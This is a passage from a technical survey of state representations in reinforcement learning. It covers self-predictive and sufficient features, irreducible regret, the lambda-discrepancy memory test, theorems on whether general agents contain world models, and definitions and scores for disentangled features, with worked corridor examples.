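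In the three-class solution, the "go forward" class doesn't include the reading, so an agent that remembers only its current class won't know which way to turn at the junction. A memory that the agent updates needs four classes, one for each combination of location (corridor or junction) and reading. If the policy can also use the current observation, remembering the reading alone is enough. Similarly, an agent that updates its features and must preserve every value needs 20 classes, not 11.

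These four classes carry the same information as the cue reading and junction flag. They are enough for the best policy, but they are not self-predictive without the cell number. Sinha and Mahajan use the same two conditions, reward prediction and next-feature prediction, to guarantee that an agent loses nothing by acting on its summary of the history. A summary that fails these conditions may still be good enough.

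Next-feature prediction does not imply that features can be updated step by step, although Ni and colleagues argue that it does and also assume such updates throughout. Suppose an agent sees two coin tosses and must then say whether they matched. Its features are constant after the first toss and record "match" or "no match" after the second. These features are self-predictive, because the chance of a match is one half whatever the first toss was. But no update rule can compute whether the tosses matched from a constant and the second toss. The need to remember the first toss therefore comes entirely from the update condition.

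The coarsest features are not always the easiest to learn with. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, cite a 2006 theorem about Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. Q-learning reaches the optimal policy if the features preserve the optimal value of every action, but if they preserve only the best action, it may fail to find that policy even though the features can express it.

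Ni and colleagues compared the levels by training otherwise identical agents to predict observations, to predict their own next features, or to learn from values alone. When they added 16 to 256 dimensions of random noise to the observations of simulated robots, the agents that predicted observations deteriorated much faster than the self-predictive ones. The agents that learned from values alone did worst, although their objective didn't require them to represent the noise. In 20 grid-world tasks with clean observations and a reward only for success, predicting observations worked best, followed by self-prediction and then values alone. Learning a finer state is thus harder when much of what the agent observes is irrelevant, but predicting observations gives the agent something to learn from when rewards are rare.

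How coarse a state can be also depends on the available actions. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) observes that adding options changes both the agent's choices and the best result they are compared with. If the corridor's junction had a third exit that always gave a reward of 0.9, the agent should take it regardless of the cue, and two classes would be enough. If the third exit gave 0.7, the agent would still need the reading.

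### When uncertainty costs nothing

Merging states creates uncertainty, but some uncertainty remains even when the agent uses its entire history. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, work out when this remaining uncertainty reduces performance. They define the irreducible regret, D, as the gap in expected cost between the best decision that the history allows and the decision of an agent that sees the true state.

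D is zero exactly when a single action is optimal in all the true states consistent with the history. An agent that can't tell whether it is in the third or the fourth cell of the corridor loses nothing, because it should go forward in both. It also loses nothing there by not knowing which arm is rewarded. That uncertainty causes a loss at the junction, where the correct turn depends on the rewarded arm.

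For a choice between two actions, Meng and colleagues give an exact formula. Let δ be the cost of one action minus the cost of the other, which depends on the true state. Then

D = ½ ( E|δ| − |E δ| ),

where the averages are over the true states, weighted by the belief. At the junction, count a reward of 1 as a cost of −1, and let δ be the cost of turning left minus the cost of turning right. After the cue has read "left", δ is −1 with probability 0.8 and +1 with probability 0.2. So E|δ| = 1, E δ = −0.6, and

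D = ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

This matches the difference between the reward of 1 that an agent would get if it could see the arm and the 0.8 it gets by following the cue. Better features cannot recover the 0.2. The formula also works for the tiger problem if the agent has to open a door after a single sound. There δ is 110 with probability 0.85 and −110 with probability 0.15, so D = ½ (110 − 77) = 16.5. This is the difference between the reward of 10 the agent would get if it knew where the tiger was and its expected reward of −6.5 after one sound.

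In a simulation by Meng and colleagues, an agent saw an object's position but not always its orientation. The orientation was ambiguous in half of the 38,400 combinations of history and goal. The possible orientations required different actions in only 27% of those ambiguous cases. In the rest, the agent did not need to know the orientation to choose the right action.

### Three numbers in place of the hidden state

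Meng and colleagues also construct features that preserve the comparison between two actions for every possible goal. An action sends an object to a point Y in a plane, and the cost is the squared distance from Y to a goal g. The final position is uncertain because it depends on the hidden state. For each action, let m be the average final position given the history, and v the average squared distance of the final position from the origin. The expected cost is then v − 2 g·m + |g|², where g·m multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results. The last term is the same for both actions, so the difference in their expected costs is

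Δ = κ − 2 g·d,

with κ = v₀ − v₁ and d = m₀ − m₁. Since d has two coordinates, the features are three numbers: κ, d₁ and d₂. Meng and colleagues call them a *Hilbert state*, after the mathematical term for a space in which one can multiply vectors in this way. The agent chooses action 0 if Δ is negative and action 1 if it is positive.

Suppose a robot can push a puck in two ways, and the puck has a hidden spin that is equally likely to be clockwise or anticlockwise. Push 0 sends it to (0, 0) or (4, 0), depending on the spin. Push 1 always sends it to (2, 1). The averages are m₀ = (2, 0), v₀ = 8, m₁ = (2, 1) and v₁ = 5, so the three numbers are κ = 3 and d = (0, −1). For a goal at (2, 0), Δ = 3 and the robot should use push 1, even though the average landing point of push 0 is exactly the goal. For a goal at (2, −2), Δ = 3 − 4 = −1 and push 0 is better. The same three numbers are enough to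 choose the better push for any goal in the plane, so the robot doesn't need to find out which way the puck spins.

In all 38,400 cases of the orientation experiment, these features led to the same action as a calculation over every possible orientation. Features that kept only the average positions led to a different action in 0.6% of cases.

The result covers only two actions, outcomes in a plane and costs equal to squared distance. Three numbers are the minimum only for features that give the exact cost difference through a formula of this multiplicative kind, and a nonlinear rule that only has to pick the right action might need fewer. The features also describe a single decision, with no rule for updating them as new observations arrive. Learning them requires the outcomes of both actions after the same history, which a simulator can supply but ordinary experience doesn't. When Meng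 and colleagues trained networks on partly masked radar images, the three numbers had no clear advantage over average positions, and a network that predicted the cost difference separately for each of nine goals did slightly better.

### Features that predict the agent's own actions

A common way to train features is to predict which action the agent took between two observations, one of the substitute tasks in the survey by Lesort and colleagues. Researchers call this an *inverse model*. It seems to offer a good compromise, because it leads the features to keep whatever the agent can influence and drop the rest. Rakelly and colleagues examine it in its ideal form, with unlimited data, where it maximises

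I(aₜ ; zₜ₊ₖ | zₜ),

the information that later features add about the action to what the current features already provide.

*Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?* (Rakelly, 2022) proves that features can contain all the information needed to infer an action from the situations before and after it, yet still be insufficient for control. In its example, a car approaching a traffic light can stop or go, and comparing the car's situation before and after shows which it did. The colour of the light adds nothing to this comparison, because the car can't change it. Features that leave out the colour therefore predict the action perfectly, but the car needs the colour to decide what to do. Requiring the features to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help, because the reward is the same under both colours until the car has acted.

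The same weakness appears in the corridor. If the agent gathers its data by acting at random, the cell numbers before and after each step contain all the available information about the action, so adding the cue reading or the colour doesn't help. Features that hold only the cell number therefore maximise the inverse objective, but the agent earns 0.5 with them.

Rakelly and colleagues also tested the problem in a video game in which the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit but cannot control the fruit. They trained features on recorded play, froze them, and then trained agents on them. Agents learned more slowly and ended with lower scores when they used features from an inverse model than when they used features trained to predict the next features from the current ones and the action. A separate network could locate the fruit accurately from the predictive features but not from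 the inverse-model features. The gap widened when the researchers added randomly coloured circles to the background.

Rakelly and colleagues prove that forward prediction gives features that are sufficient for every reward function if it includes the action, by maximising I(zₜ₊₁ ; zₜ, aₜ). Without the action, the objective can merge states that have the same possible successors but need different actions to reach them. In one example with four states, this halves the reward from 1.0 to 0.5. Including the action prevents this, but the objective still keeps too much, because it retains everything predictable, such as roadside buildings that have no bearing on driving.

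All these proofs assume that the agent sees the full state. The forward objective would also reward an agent with memory as much for remembering a random number as for remembering the cue, because any number the agent stores predicts itself at the next step.

### Detecting missing memory without the true state

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no list of true variables to compare its features with, and may not know whether it needs memory. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) derives a test from two ways of estimating values. The first adds the next reward to the estimated value of the situation that follows, which is valid only if the features of that situation contain everything relevant. The second averages the total reward the agent went on to receive, and does not need this assumption.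 A parameter λ blends the two, with λ = 0 giving the one-step estimate and λ = 1 the full average. The *λ-discrepancy* is the size of the difference between the value estimates at two settings of λ.

A corridor agent without memory might go forward to the junction and then turn left two times in three. Ignoring the discount, it earns 0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.6 on average when the cue reads "left" and 0.4 when it reads "right". The one-step estimate passes value backwards from the junction, where the two kinds of episode look the same, so the junction, the corridor and both readings of the cue all get a value of 0.5. At the entrance, this estimate differs from the average return by 0.1 for either reading, which shows that the agent has lost information on the way. If the agent remembers the reading, the junction has separate values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the discrepancy disappears.

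Allen and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy when the observations reveal the state, as in a Markov decision process. In other environments, if any policy produces a discrepancy, almost all policies do. One exception in the corridor is an agent that turns left exactly half the time. It earns 0.5 after either reading, so its estimates agree, but any preference for one side makes them differ.

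The test fails to detect that some environments require memory. In one example from Allen and colleagues, the agent sees two colours in succession and must go up if they belong to the same family and down otherwise. As with the two coin tosses, neither colour is informative by itself, and every observation has an expected reward of zero under every policy, so the discrepancy is always zero. Adding a single bit of memory with random update rules is almost always enough to make it nonzero.

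Passing the test can also require more memory than good decisions do. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and an agent always follows the cue, remembering the reading but not the cell. Its features give the corridor cells one shared value, which is 0.48 by the full average and 0.34 by the one-step estimate when each visit is weighted by its discount, so a discrepancy remains. Minimising it would push the agent to count cells, although its four classes already allow the best policy.

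An agent can compute the discrepancy from observations, actions and rewards alone, so it can reduce the discrepancy during training. Allen and colleagues gave a recurrent network two value estimates with different λ and penalised the difference between them. They tested this on versions of Battleship and Pac-Man and on two sizes of a task in which a rover with noisy sensors looks for valuable rocks. In all four, the agents learned faster and scored higher than the same network without the penalty. On the larger rover task, agents without the penalty learned to leave at once for a small reward and never improved, while those with it learned to look for rocks. The proofs apply to converged value estimates, and early in training a discrepancy may simply mean that the estimates are still wrong.

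## Whether successful agents must represent the state

Wang and colleagues remark that features which capture the true state "may not be necessary." This holds for the corridor's single task, where four classes of memory are enough for the best policy. But since 2025 several theorems have shown that an agent must hold a good deal of information about its environment to succeed at many tasks.

Three easily confused claims each need their own evidence: that the agent contains information about the state somewhere, that each variable has its own feature, and that training an agent to hold this information would improve its performance.

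### From one reward to many goals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much the optimal policy for a single reward reveals about a fully observed environment with n states and m actions. If all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the policy gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about them, for any reward that differs between at least two states.

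The proof uses a symmetry among the mⁿ deterministic policies. Exchanging the effects of actions can turn any environment in which one policy is best into one in which another is best. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments, so knowing the best policy narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of the environments.

With 160 states and four actions, as in the corridor, this comes to 320 bits. A full description of the transitions would need 160 × 4 × 159 = 101,760 probabilities, so the policy reveals very little of it. A plain table of best actions also contains all 320 bits, so the agent need not have anything most people would call a model.

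Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that one can recover the transition function from the choices of an agent that can pursue many goals, without looking inside the agent. They assume that the agent sees the true state and can get from any state to any other, that there are finitely many states, and that the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal along with its history and follows a deterministic policy. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a certain state, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

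The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a step forward succeeds with an unknown probability. The agent can achieve the goal either by starting with action L and then succeeding at most k times in ten attempts, or by starting with action R and succeeding more than k times. An optimal agent's first action therefore shows which outcome is more likely. If the true probability is 0.9, the chance of more than eight successes is 0.74 and the chance of more than nine is 0.35, so the agent starts with R for every k up to 8 and with L from 9 onwards. The switch at nine out of ten gives the estimate 0.9.

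If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition with probability P = 0.9 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.13 with goals of depth 11 and 0.04 with goals of depth 101. If the agent succeeds half as often as an optimal one, the error is at most 0.06 at depth 101. For a rare transition with P = 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is more than four times P, so the agent may have almost no information about that transition.

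This result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach in a single step while its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. The agent may not have to be good at every goal, though. The researchers tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

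The theorem recovers a model of how states change. It does not concern how the agent represents its current state, because the agent observes that directly. It also doesn't show that the agent plans with the model. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know when part of the state is hidden, and three papers from 2026 address this question.

### Betting on what comes next

*What Capable Agents Must Know* replaces goals about states with bets on observations. In each bet, the agent answers yes or no to whether a certain event will follow if it takes a certain sequence of actions, and wins if it is right. These are the same kind of tests that define predictive states. The agent may randomise, and it only has to do well on average over some distribution of histories and tests.

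If the event has probability p, the better answer wins with probability ½ + m, where m = |p − ½|. An agent that gives the worse answer with probability w loses the following fraction of the best possible success rate:

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m).

Merging two histories forces such a loss when they require opposite answers. In the corridor, suppose the test is whether a left turn at the junction brings the reward, and count the reward as an observation. The probability is 0.8 after one cue reading and 0.2 after the other, so m is 0.3 both times. An agent with the same memory after both readings must give the same answer, or randomise with the same odds. Its chances of giving the worse answer after the two readings therefore add up to 1 and average ½, which makes its average loss ½ × 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.375. This is the difference between winning 80% of the bets and winning half of them, as a fraction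 of the 80%.

If only one bet in ten is about the rewarded arm, an agent must distinguish the readings in its memory to keep its average loss over all bets below 0.0375.

But not every difference in predictions matters for these bets. If an event has probability 0.9 after one history and 0.6 after another, the best answer is "yes" both times, so the agent can merge the two histories without betting any worse. The paper constructs two environments in which, after a certain history, every test has the same best answer, although some of the probabilities differ. So one can't always recover the predictive state, even from a complete record of perfect answers.

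More demanding bets can require the agent to distinguish the two histories. In these bets, the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the lottery wins 75% of the time, the agent should bet on the event after the first history and enter the lottery after the second. This strategy wins 82.5% of the time on average, while an agent that has merged the two histories wins only 75%. If the agent faces ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning for each test and always chooses correctly, its choices reveal the probabilities with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05.

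One can't in general recover the hidden states, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. One also can't recover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, if each of two levers pays out half the time, even someone who knows these probabilities exactly can't tell whether the second lever would have paid out on an occasion when the first did not. And if no bet concerns the colour of the corridor's wall, the agent's features need not retain it.

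The paper derives a result it calls "informational modularity". If the bets fall into several groups, a successful agent's memory must keep the distinctions needed for each group, but it need not have separate parts. The packed number from 0 to 159 keeps the cell, the colour and the cue reading in a single feature, and a policy that can unpack it will do as well on every group of bets as one with three separate features. The paper also proves that two agents with minimal memories for the same bets must have the same memory up to a reversible relabelling. Packing variables into one number is a reversible relabelling, so these theorems give no reason to prefer disentangled features.

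### Goals about states the agent cannot see

In another extension, goals still refer to true states, but the agent sees only observations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that one can still recover the transition probabilities from such an agent, even if it randomises. The agent's failure rate must be below one half, because an agent could reach that rate by tossing a coin between the two options of every either-or goal, and its choices would then reveal nothing about the transitions. For a transition with probability 0.9 and goals that require 100 attempts, the estimate recovered from an optimal agent has an error of at most 0.05.

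This holds even if all states look alike. The goals have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can act at random and will eventually make all 100 attempts without ever knowing which state it is in. The number of successes depends only on the transition probability. The agent needs knowledge only for its first action, when it commits to "at most k" or "more than k", and it may achieve the goal without noticing. For these goals, the agent therefore has to know how its world works, but its features need not track the current state.

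The result fails if the goals are about observations instead. When all states give the same observation, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so one can't recover them from it. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the theorem, because wandering at random would no longer be optimal. It is an open question which transitions one can recover in less extreme cases. Many ordinary tasks are of this kind. In the corridor, for example, the reward depends on a hidden variable, but the agent sees whether it gets the reward.

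### Remembering a hidden condition

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that see everything except one condition, which stays the same for a whole episode and changes what actions do. It calls each possible condition a domain. Suppose that two domains require different actions at the same place for the same goal, that every good policy passes through this place, and that a wrong action there reduces performance by at least a certain amount. An agent that performs close enough to the optimum in both domains must arrive there with different memories in each, or at least with different probabilities of each memory. The closer it is to the optimum, the larger the difference must be. If some action there is good in both domains, the theorem does not require the agent to tell them apart.

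The optimum here is the performance of an agent that knows the domain. No agent can reach it in the corridor, because the 80% cue leaves an unavoidable loss of 0.2. If the cue were perfectly reliable, the same reasoning would show that the memory must retain the arm.

A single bit can distinguish two domains without revealing what each action does in either. To recover the effects of actions, Yamin and colleagues add goals whose values are predictions about the next state, and they assume that the agent's memory is enough to estimate these values. The result follows largely from this assumption, because a memory from which one can estimate every such value already contains the predictions.

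Yamin and colleagues used a T-shaped maze in which the "up" and "down" actions have swapped effects in half of the episodes. The agent sees its position and which arm is the goal, but it must try a move to find out whether the actions are swapped. They trained each type of agent eight times for 5,000 episodes. They then trained a probe to predict from the features at the junction whether the actions were swapped, and a second network to predict the next position from the features and the action.

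| Agent | Success rate | Probe accuracy on return visits to the junction | Error in predicting the next position | Error when ignoring the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% | 28% | 28% |
| Window of three steps | 88% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 75% | 97% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 78% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

On the first visit to the junction, the probe did no better than chance for any of the four agents, because nothing had yet revealed the domain. The agent without memory did worse than the 50% it would have got by always choosing the same arm, and it often stayed at the junction until time ran out.

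The recurrent agents' features predicted the next position better than the window agent's, but the recurrent agents were no more successful. Missing information probably did not limit their success. A recurrent agent that Yamin and colleagues gave the domain directly also succeeded only 78% of the time, whereas a memoryless agent given the same information always succeeded.

### What recurrent networks learn about the belief

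The theorems don't show what ordinary training produces. Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network to estimate the value of each action, and periodically during training they estimated the mutual information between the network's memory and the belief. They used T-mazes with a perfectly reliable cue and corridors of 50 or 100 steps. In another version of the shorter maze, a random move replaced the chosen one 30% of the time. In another task, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a map towards a summit and senses only its altitude, with noise. A harder version also hides which of four directions the agent is facing.

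Information about the belief and the agent's return generally rose together. The correlation between them was 0.82 in the shorter maze, 0.53 in the longer one, 0.55 in the one with random moves, and 0.59 and 0.60 in the two versions of Mountain Hike. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was between 0.62 and 0.67 in four of the tasks but only 0.30 in the easier Mountain Hike. These figures combine measurements from different stages of training, so they partly reflect both quantities increasing during training.

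In the 50-step maze, every network that reached the maximum return had at least five bits of information about the belief. The belief singles out one of 102 states, which takes 6.7 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5. The task requires only one bit of memory, however, so this result does not show that an agent needs the belief. Most of the other bits concern the agent's position. The networks need position to estimate discounted values, which change with every step towards the reward. The five-bit minimum therefore seems to reflect the learning method more than the task.

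To test whether networks also learn irrelevant information, Lambrechts and colleagues added one or four variables that drift at random and have no effect on the reward. The agent observed them with noise. During training, information about the relevant part of the belief increased and information about the irrelevant part decreased, and both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. The paper plots the decrease but gives no overall figure. The decrease was far from complete. In the 50-step maze with four added variables, one standard type of network still held more information about the added variables than about the relevant ones, because there was more to know about the added ones. Another type did not discard the irrelevant information in the maze even with only one added variable, and with four it also failed to reach a good return.

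Reversibly recoding the features doesn't change mutual information, so these measurements can't show whether the networks kept position and cue in separate features. They also don't show that more information about the belief causes better performance. Lambrechts and colleagues propose training networks to increase this information but did not try it.

### Different features for acting and for estimating value

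Many agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values to guide the actor's learning. The two can share one set of features or learn separate ones. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared these designs on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with many generated levels. The table shows how the information in separate features differed from that in shared features, for agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm.

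| Information about | Actor's features | Critic's features |
|---|---|---|
| which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| the value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| the action taken between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| which features follow which in time | −96% | +324% |

An example in the paper shows why the actor and critic need different features. An agent on an assembly line accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The actor's features only need to distinguish parts to accept from parts to reject. The critic needs to know how many parts are left, because this determines how much reward is still to come, but that number doesn't reveal whether the current part is defective. The smallest sufficient features for the critic are therefore useless for choosing actions. Both the actor's and the critic's features leave out most of the true state.

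Neither set of features has to be Markov. Features are certain to be Markov if they hold as much of both kinds of information in the last two rows of the table as the true state does. Garcin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the sum of these two amounts of information and the agents' performance. Separate features still worked better than shared ones, even when the network with shared features had four times as many parameters.

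Garcin and colleagues also tried additional training objectives, which provide some indirect evidence on whether training for particular information helps. None of the objectives used the true state, and the agents computed their features from observations without a memory. Training the actor's features to predict the game's dynamics tended to help two algorithms that train on large, varied batches of data, but not PPO. Training them to reflect differences in value generally hurt performance. Training on altered images helped all three algorithms but barely changed the four quantities in the table. Garcin and colleagues suggest that what the information is about matters less to the actor than whether it holds across levels. Features that identify the training level can lead the actor to memorise solutions that fail on new levels.

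Extra objectives for the critic can affect the actor even when the two share no features, because the critic's estimates influence which actions the actor learns to take and therefore which situations the agent sees. In most cases, training the critic's features to reflect differences in value led the agent to collect observations more informative about value, and for PPO this made performance worse.

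## Disentangled features

Nothing in the evidence so far favours features that keep cell, arm and colour apart. Disentanglement is the criterion that requires this separation.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that no definition is widely accepted, but that most share one idea: a change in a single factor of variation should change a single feature. In the strict form, each factor zₖ has exactly one feature cⱼ, with

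cⱼ = hⱼ(zₖ),

where hⱼ is a reversible function of one variable. The order and units of the features don't matter. A looser form gives each factor a block of features, as long as the blocks don't overlap.

In the corridor, separate features for the cell, the colour and the cue reading are disentangled. The features "cell + reading" and "cell − reading" are not, because one step forward changes both. The packed number from 0 to 159 isn't either, because it changes with all three variables.

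### A definition based on transformations

The common definition takes the list of factors as given. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts instead from the ways the world can change. In its example, an object moves left, right, up and down on a grid, reappearing on the opposite side if it leaves, and changes colour in steps around a colour circle. These changes are all reversible and form a mathematical group, which splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. Features are disentangled with respect to this split if they divide into three blocks and each subgroup changes only its own block.

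The features must also change in step with the world. If f maps world states w to features and g is any of the changes, then

f(g · w) = g · f(w),

as *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) restates the condition. Changing the world and then computing the features gives the same result as computing the features and then applying the matching change to them.

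A stronger version of the definition requires each of these matching changes to be linear. Suppose the grid has five columns, numbered 0 to 4. A single feature that holds the column number x meets the basic definition, but a step to the right adds 1 in the first four columns and subtracts 4 in the last, which is not linear. The two features cos(72° · x) and sin(72° · x) place the columns on a circle, so every step to the right is a rotation by 72 degrees, which is linear. Higgins and colleagues expect an agent to learn more efficiently how the world changes when its features change linearly.

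This definition settles some questions that the common one leaves open. A block may have any number of features and any choice of axes, so colour can be represented as one hue or as three amounts of red, green and blue. Rotations about the three axes may seem like separate factors, but they belong in a single block because turning an object 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result if the order is reversed.

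But a group can split in more than one way. If the grid has five columns and five colours, "one step right and the next colour" and "one step right and the previous colour" also generate two separate subgroups. Features that follow this split meet the definition, although each block mixes position with colour. Higgins and colleagues consider the split into position and colour natural and suggest that agents could discover it by acting, but leave finding it to later work.

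The definition also fits the corridor poorly. The agent can't undo its first step out of the entrance, so its moves don't form a group. Switching to the next wall colour and swapping the two arms are reversible, but the agent can't do either.

### Features rotated by 45 degrees

Take two independent factors, a and b, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. Features equal to a and b are disentangled. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

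c₁ = (a + b) / √2 and c₂ = (a − b) / √2.

Both new features depend on both factors, so they are not disentangled. Their informativeness is still perfect, even for a linear probe, because a = (c₁ + c₂) / √2 and b = (c₁ − c₂) / √2. A feature that holds only a is disentangled but carries no information about b.

The rotated features also measure the state along orthogonal directions, and they are uncorrelated. If a and b had normal distributions instead, c₁ and c₂ would be fully independent. Neither orthogonality nor statistical independence therefore implies disentanglement. Disentangled features can also be dependent. If red walls usually came with a reward on the left, features that tracked colour and arm would be correlated.

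Sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once, is also distinct from disentanglement. An agent could have one feature for each of the corridor's 160 states, with a value of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Only one feature would be active at a time, but each would depend on the cell, the arm and the colour together. The three features for cell, colour and reading can all be active all the time.

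### Scoring disentanglement

The best-known score comes from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. It has three parts, disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, hence the name DCI. One first trains a probe to predict each of the K true factors from all the features. The probe must reveal how much it relies on each feature. In a linear probe on standardised features, for example, the size of a weight shows its importance. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of feature i for predicting factor j. Then

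Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ,

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ,

D = Σᵢ ρᵢ Dᵢ,

where ρᵢ is feature i's share of the total importance. Dᵢ is 1 if feature i helps to predict only one factor and 0 if it is equally important for all of them. Completeness, C, applies the same calculation to each factor, and is 1 if the probe relies on only one feature to predict it. Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictions.

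For the features a and b, each row of P is (1, 0), so D = 1. After the rotation, every weight has the same size, 1/√2, so each row of P is (½, ½) and D = 1 + 2 × ½ × log₂ ½ = 0. D falls quickly even for small rotations. At 10 degrees, the rows are about (0.85, 0.15) and D is 0.39.

Two other scores use mutual information. The mutual information gap, or MIG, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), takes each factor, finds the two features with the most information about it, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. The average over factors is the score. Modularity, from *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (2018), works feature by feature. If mᵢⱼ is the information that feature i has about factor j, and mᵢ* is the largest of these values, the modularity of the feature is

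1 − Σ mᵢⱼ² / ((K − 1) mᵢ*²),

where the sum leaves out the factor with the largest value. Each of the rotated features has half a bit of information about each factor, because c₁ reveals both factors when they are equal and neither when they differ, and c₂ does the reverse. Both scores are therefore 0.

The scores disagree in other cases. All four sets of features in the table allow perfect recovery of a and b.

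| Features | D | C | MIG | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| two copies of a and two of b | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| a and b packed into one number, plus a constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The third row assumes that the probe relies equally on both copies, and modularity in the last row ignores the constant.) The copies are disentangled in the looser sense, but the gap between the best and second-best feature is zero. The packed number is completely mixed but has the highest possible MIG because no other feature carries information about the factors. *FAVAE* (2019) describes this problem for simple data, where training could gather all the factors in one feature. The mean correlation coefficient is common in research on causal features. The form used in *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) has a similar weakness because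 it averages how well the best single feature predicts each factor.

DCI also has weaknesses. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) gives an example where a feature reflects one factor well and the others equally poorly. This is the desired behavior, but D is only 0.6 because the entropy counts all the weak influences. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that when some factors are functions of others, the scores don't separate how predictable a factor is from how disentangled the features are. It also recommends at least about 500 samples for DCI and MIG. Researchers still use these scores. For example, *GDLAM* (2026) reports modularity, MIG and DCI for features that describe the movements of a robot arm.

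In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) prove that features with perfect scores for D, C and informativeness match the factors up to order and a reversible rescaling of each one, if there are as many features as factors and every feature the probe uses has nonzero importance. They also add a score for explicitness, which measures how simple a probe can be and still predict the factors well. Features that mix the factors evenly get the worst possible D, but the best possible explicitness because a linear probe can unmix them. In tests on images of a robot arm, explicitness correlated strongly (0.96) with linear models' performance on 14 simple prediction tasks, while D and C correlated much more weakly with that performance.

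### Why observations alone don't identify the factors

All these scores require the true factors, which a learning agent doesn't have. Locatello and colleagues prove that observations alone are not enough to recover them. They show that for two or more independent factors with continuous distributions, there are infinitely many reversible ways to mix the factors so that every new factor depends on every old one but the joint distribution stays the same.

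For normal distributions with equal variance, a rotation does this. For other distributions, the proof adds a step before and after the rotation:

1. Replace each factor by its rank, the probability of a value no larger than the one observed. The ranks are uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank into the value with the same rank in a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the results.
4. Convert them back to ranks, and the ranks back to the original distributions.

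Suppose the two factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, have the values 0.9 and 0.5. Step 2 turns these into 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation of the kind above then gives 0.91 for both, and the new factors are both 0.82. If only the second original factor changes, from 0.5 to 0.9, both new factors change, to 0.97 and 0.50.

A second process could draw the new factors, undo the mixing and then render an image, and it would produce every image with the same probability as the original process. A method trained only on images can't determine which process produced them, and features that are disentangled for one process are mixed for the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data doesn't help, but that the theorem doesn't account for any special structure in real data. A method whose built-in assumptions match that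 structure may still succeed.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six disentanglement methods, seven image datasets and 50 random seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

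### From β-VAE to pairs of images

One of the six methods was the β-VAE, which Higgins et al. (2017) introduced in *Beta-VAE*. It is a version of the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which learns features by compressing images and reconstructing them. One network, the encoder, turns an image x into a mean μ and a variance σ² for each feature. The model draws a value for each feature from the corresponding normal distribution, and a second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the image from these values. Training maximises

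E[ log p(x | z) ] − β KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) ).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution q is from a fixed standard normal distribution p. For one feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is 0 for a feature that ignores the image, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 for one with μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, so the second term penalizes each precise value the model passes to the decoder.

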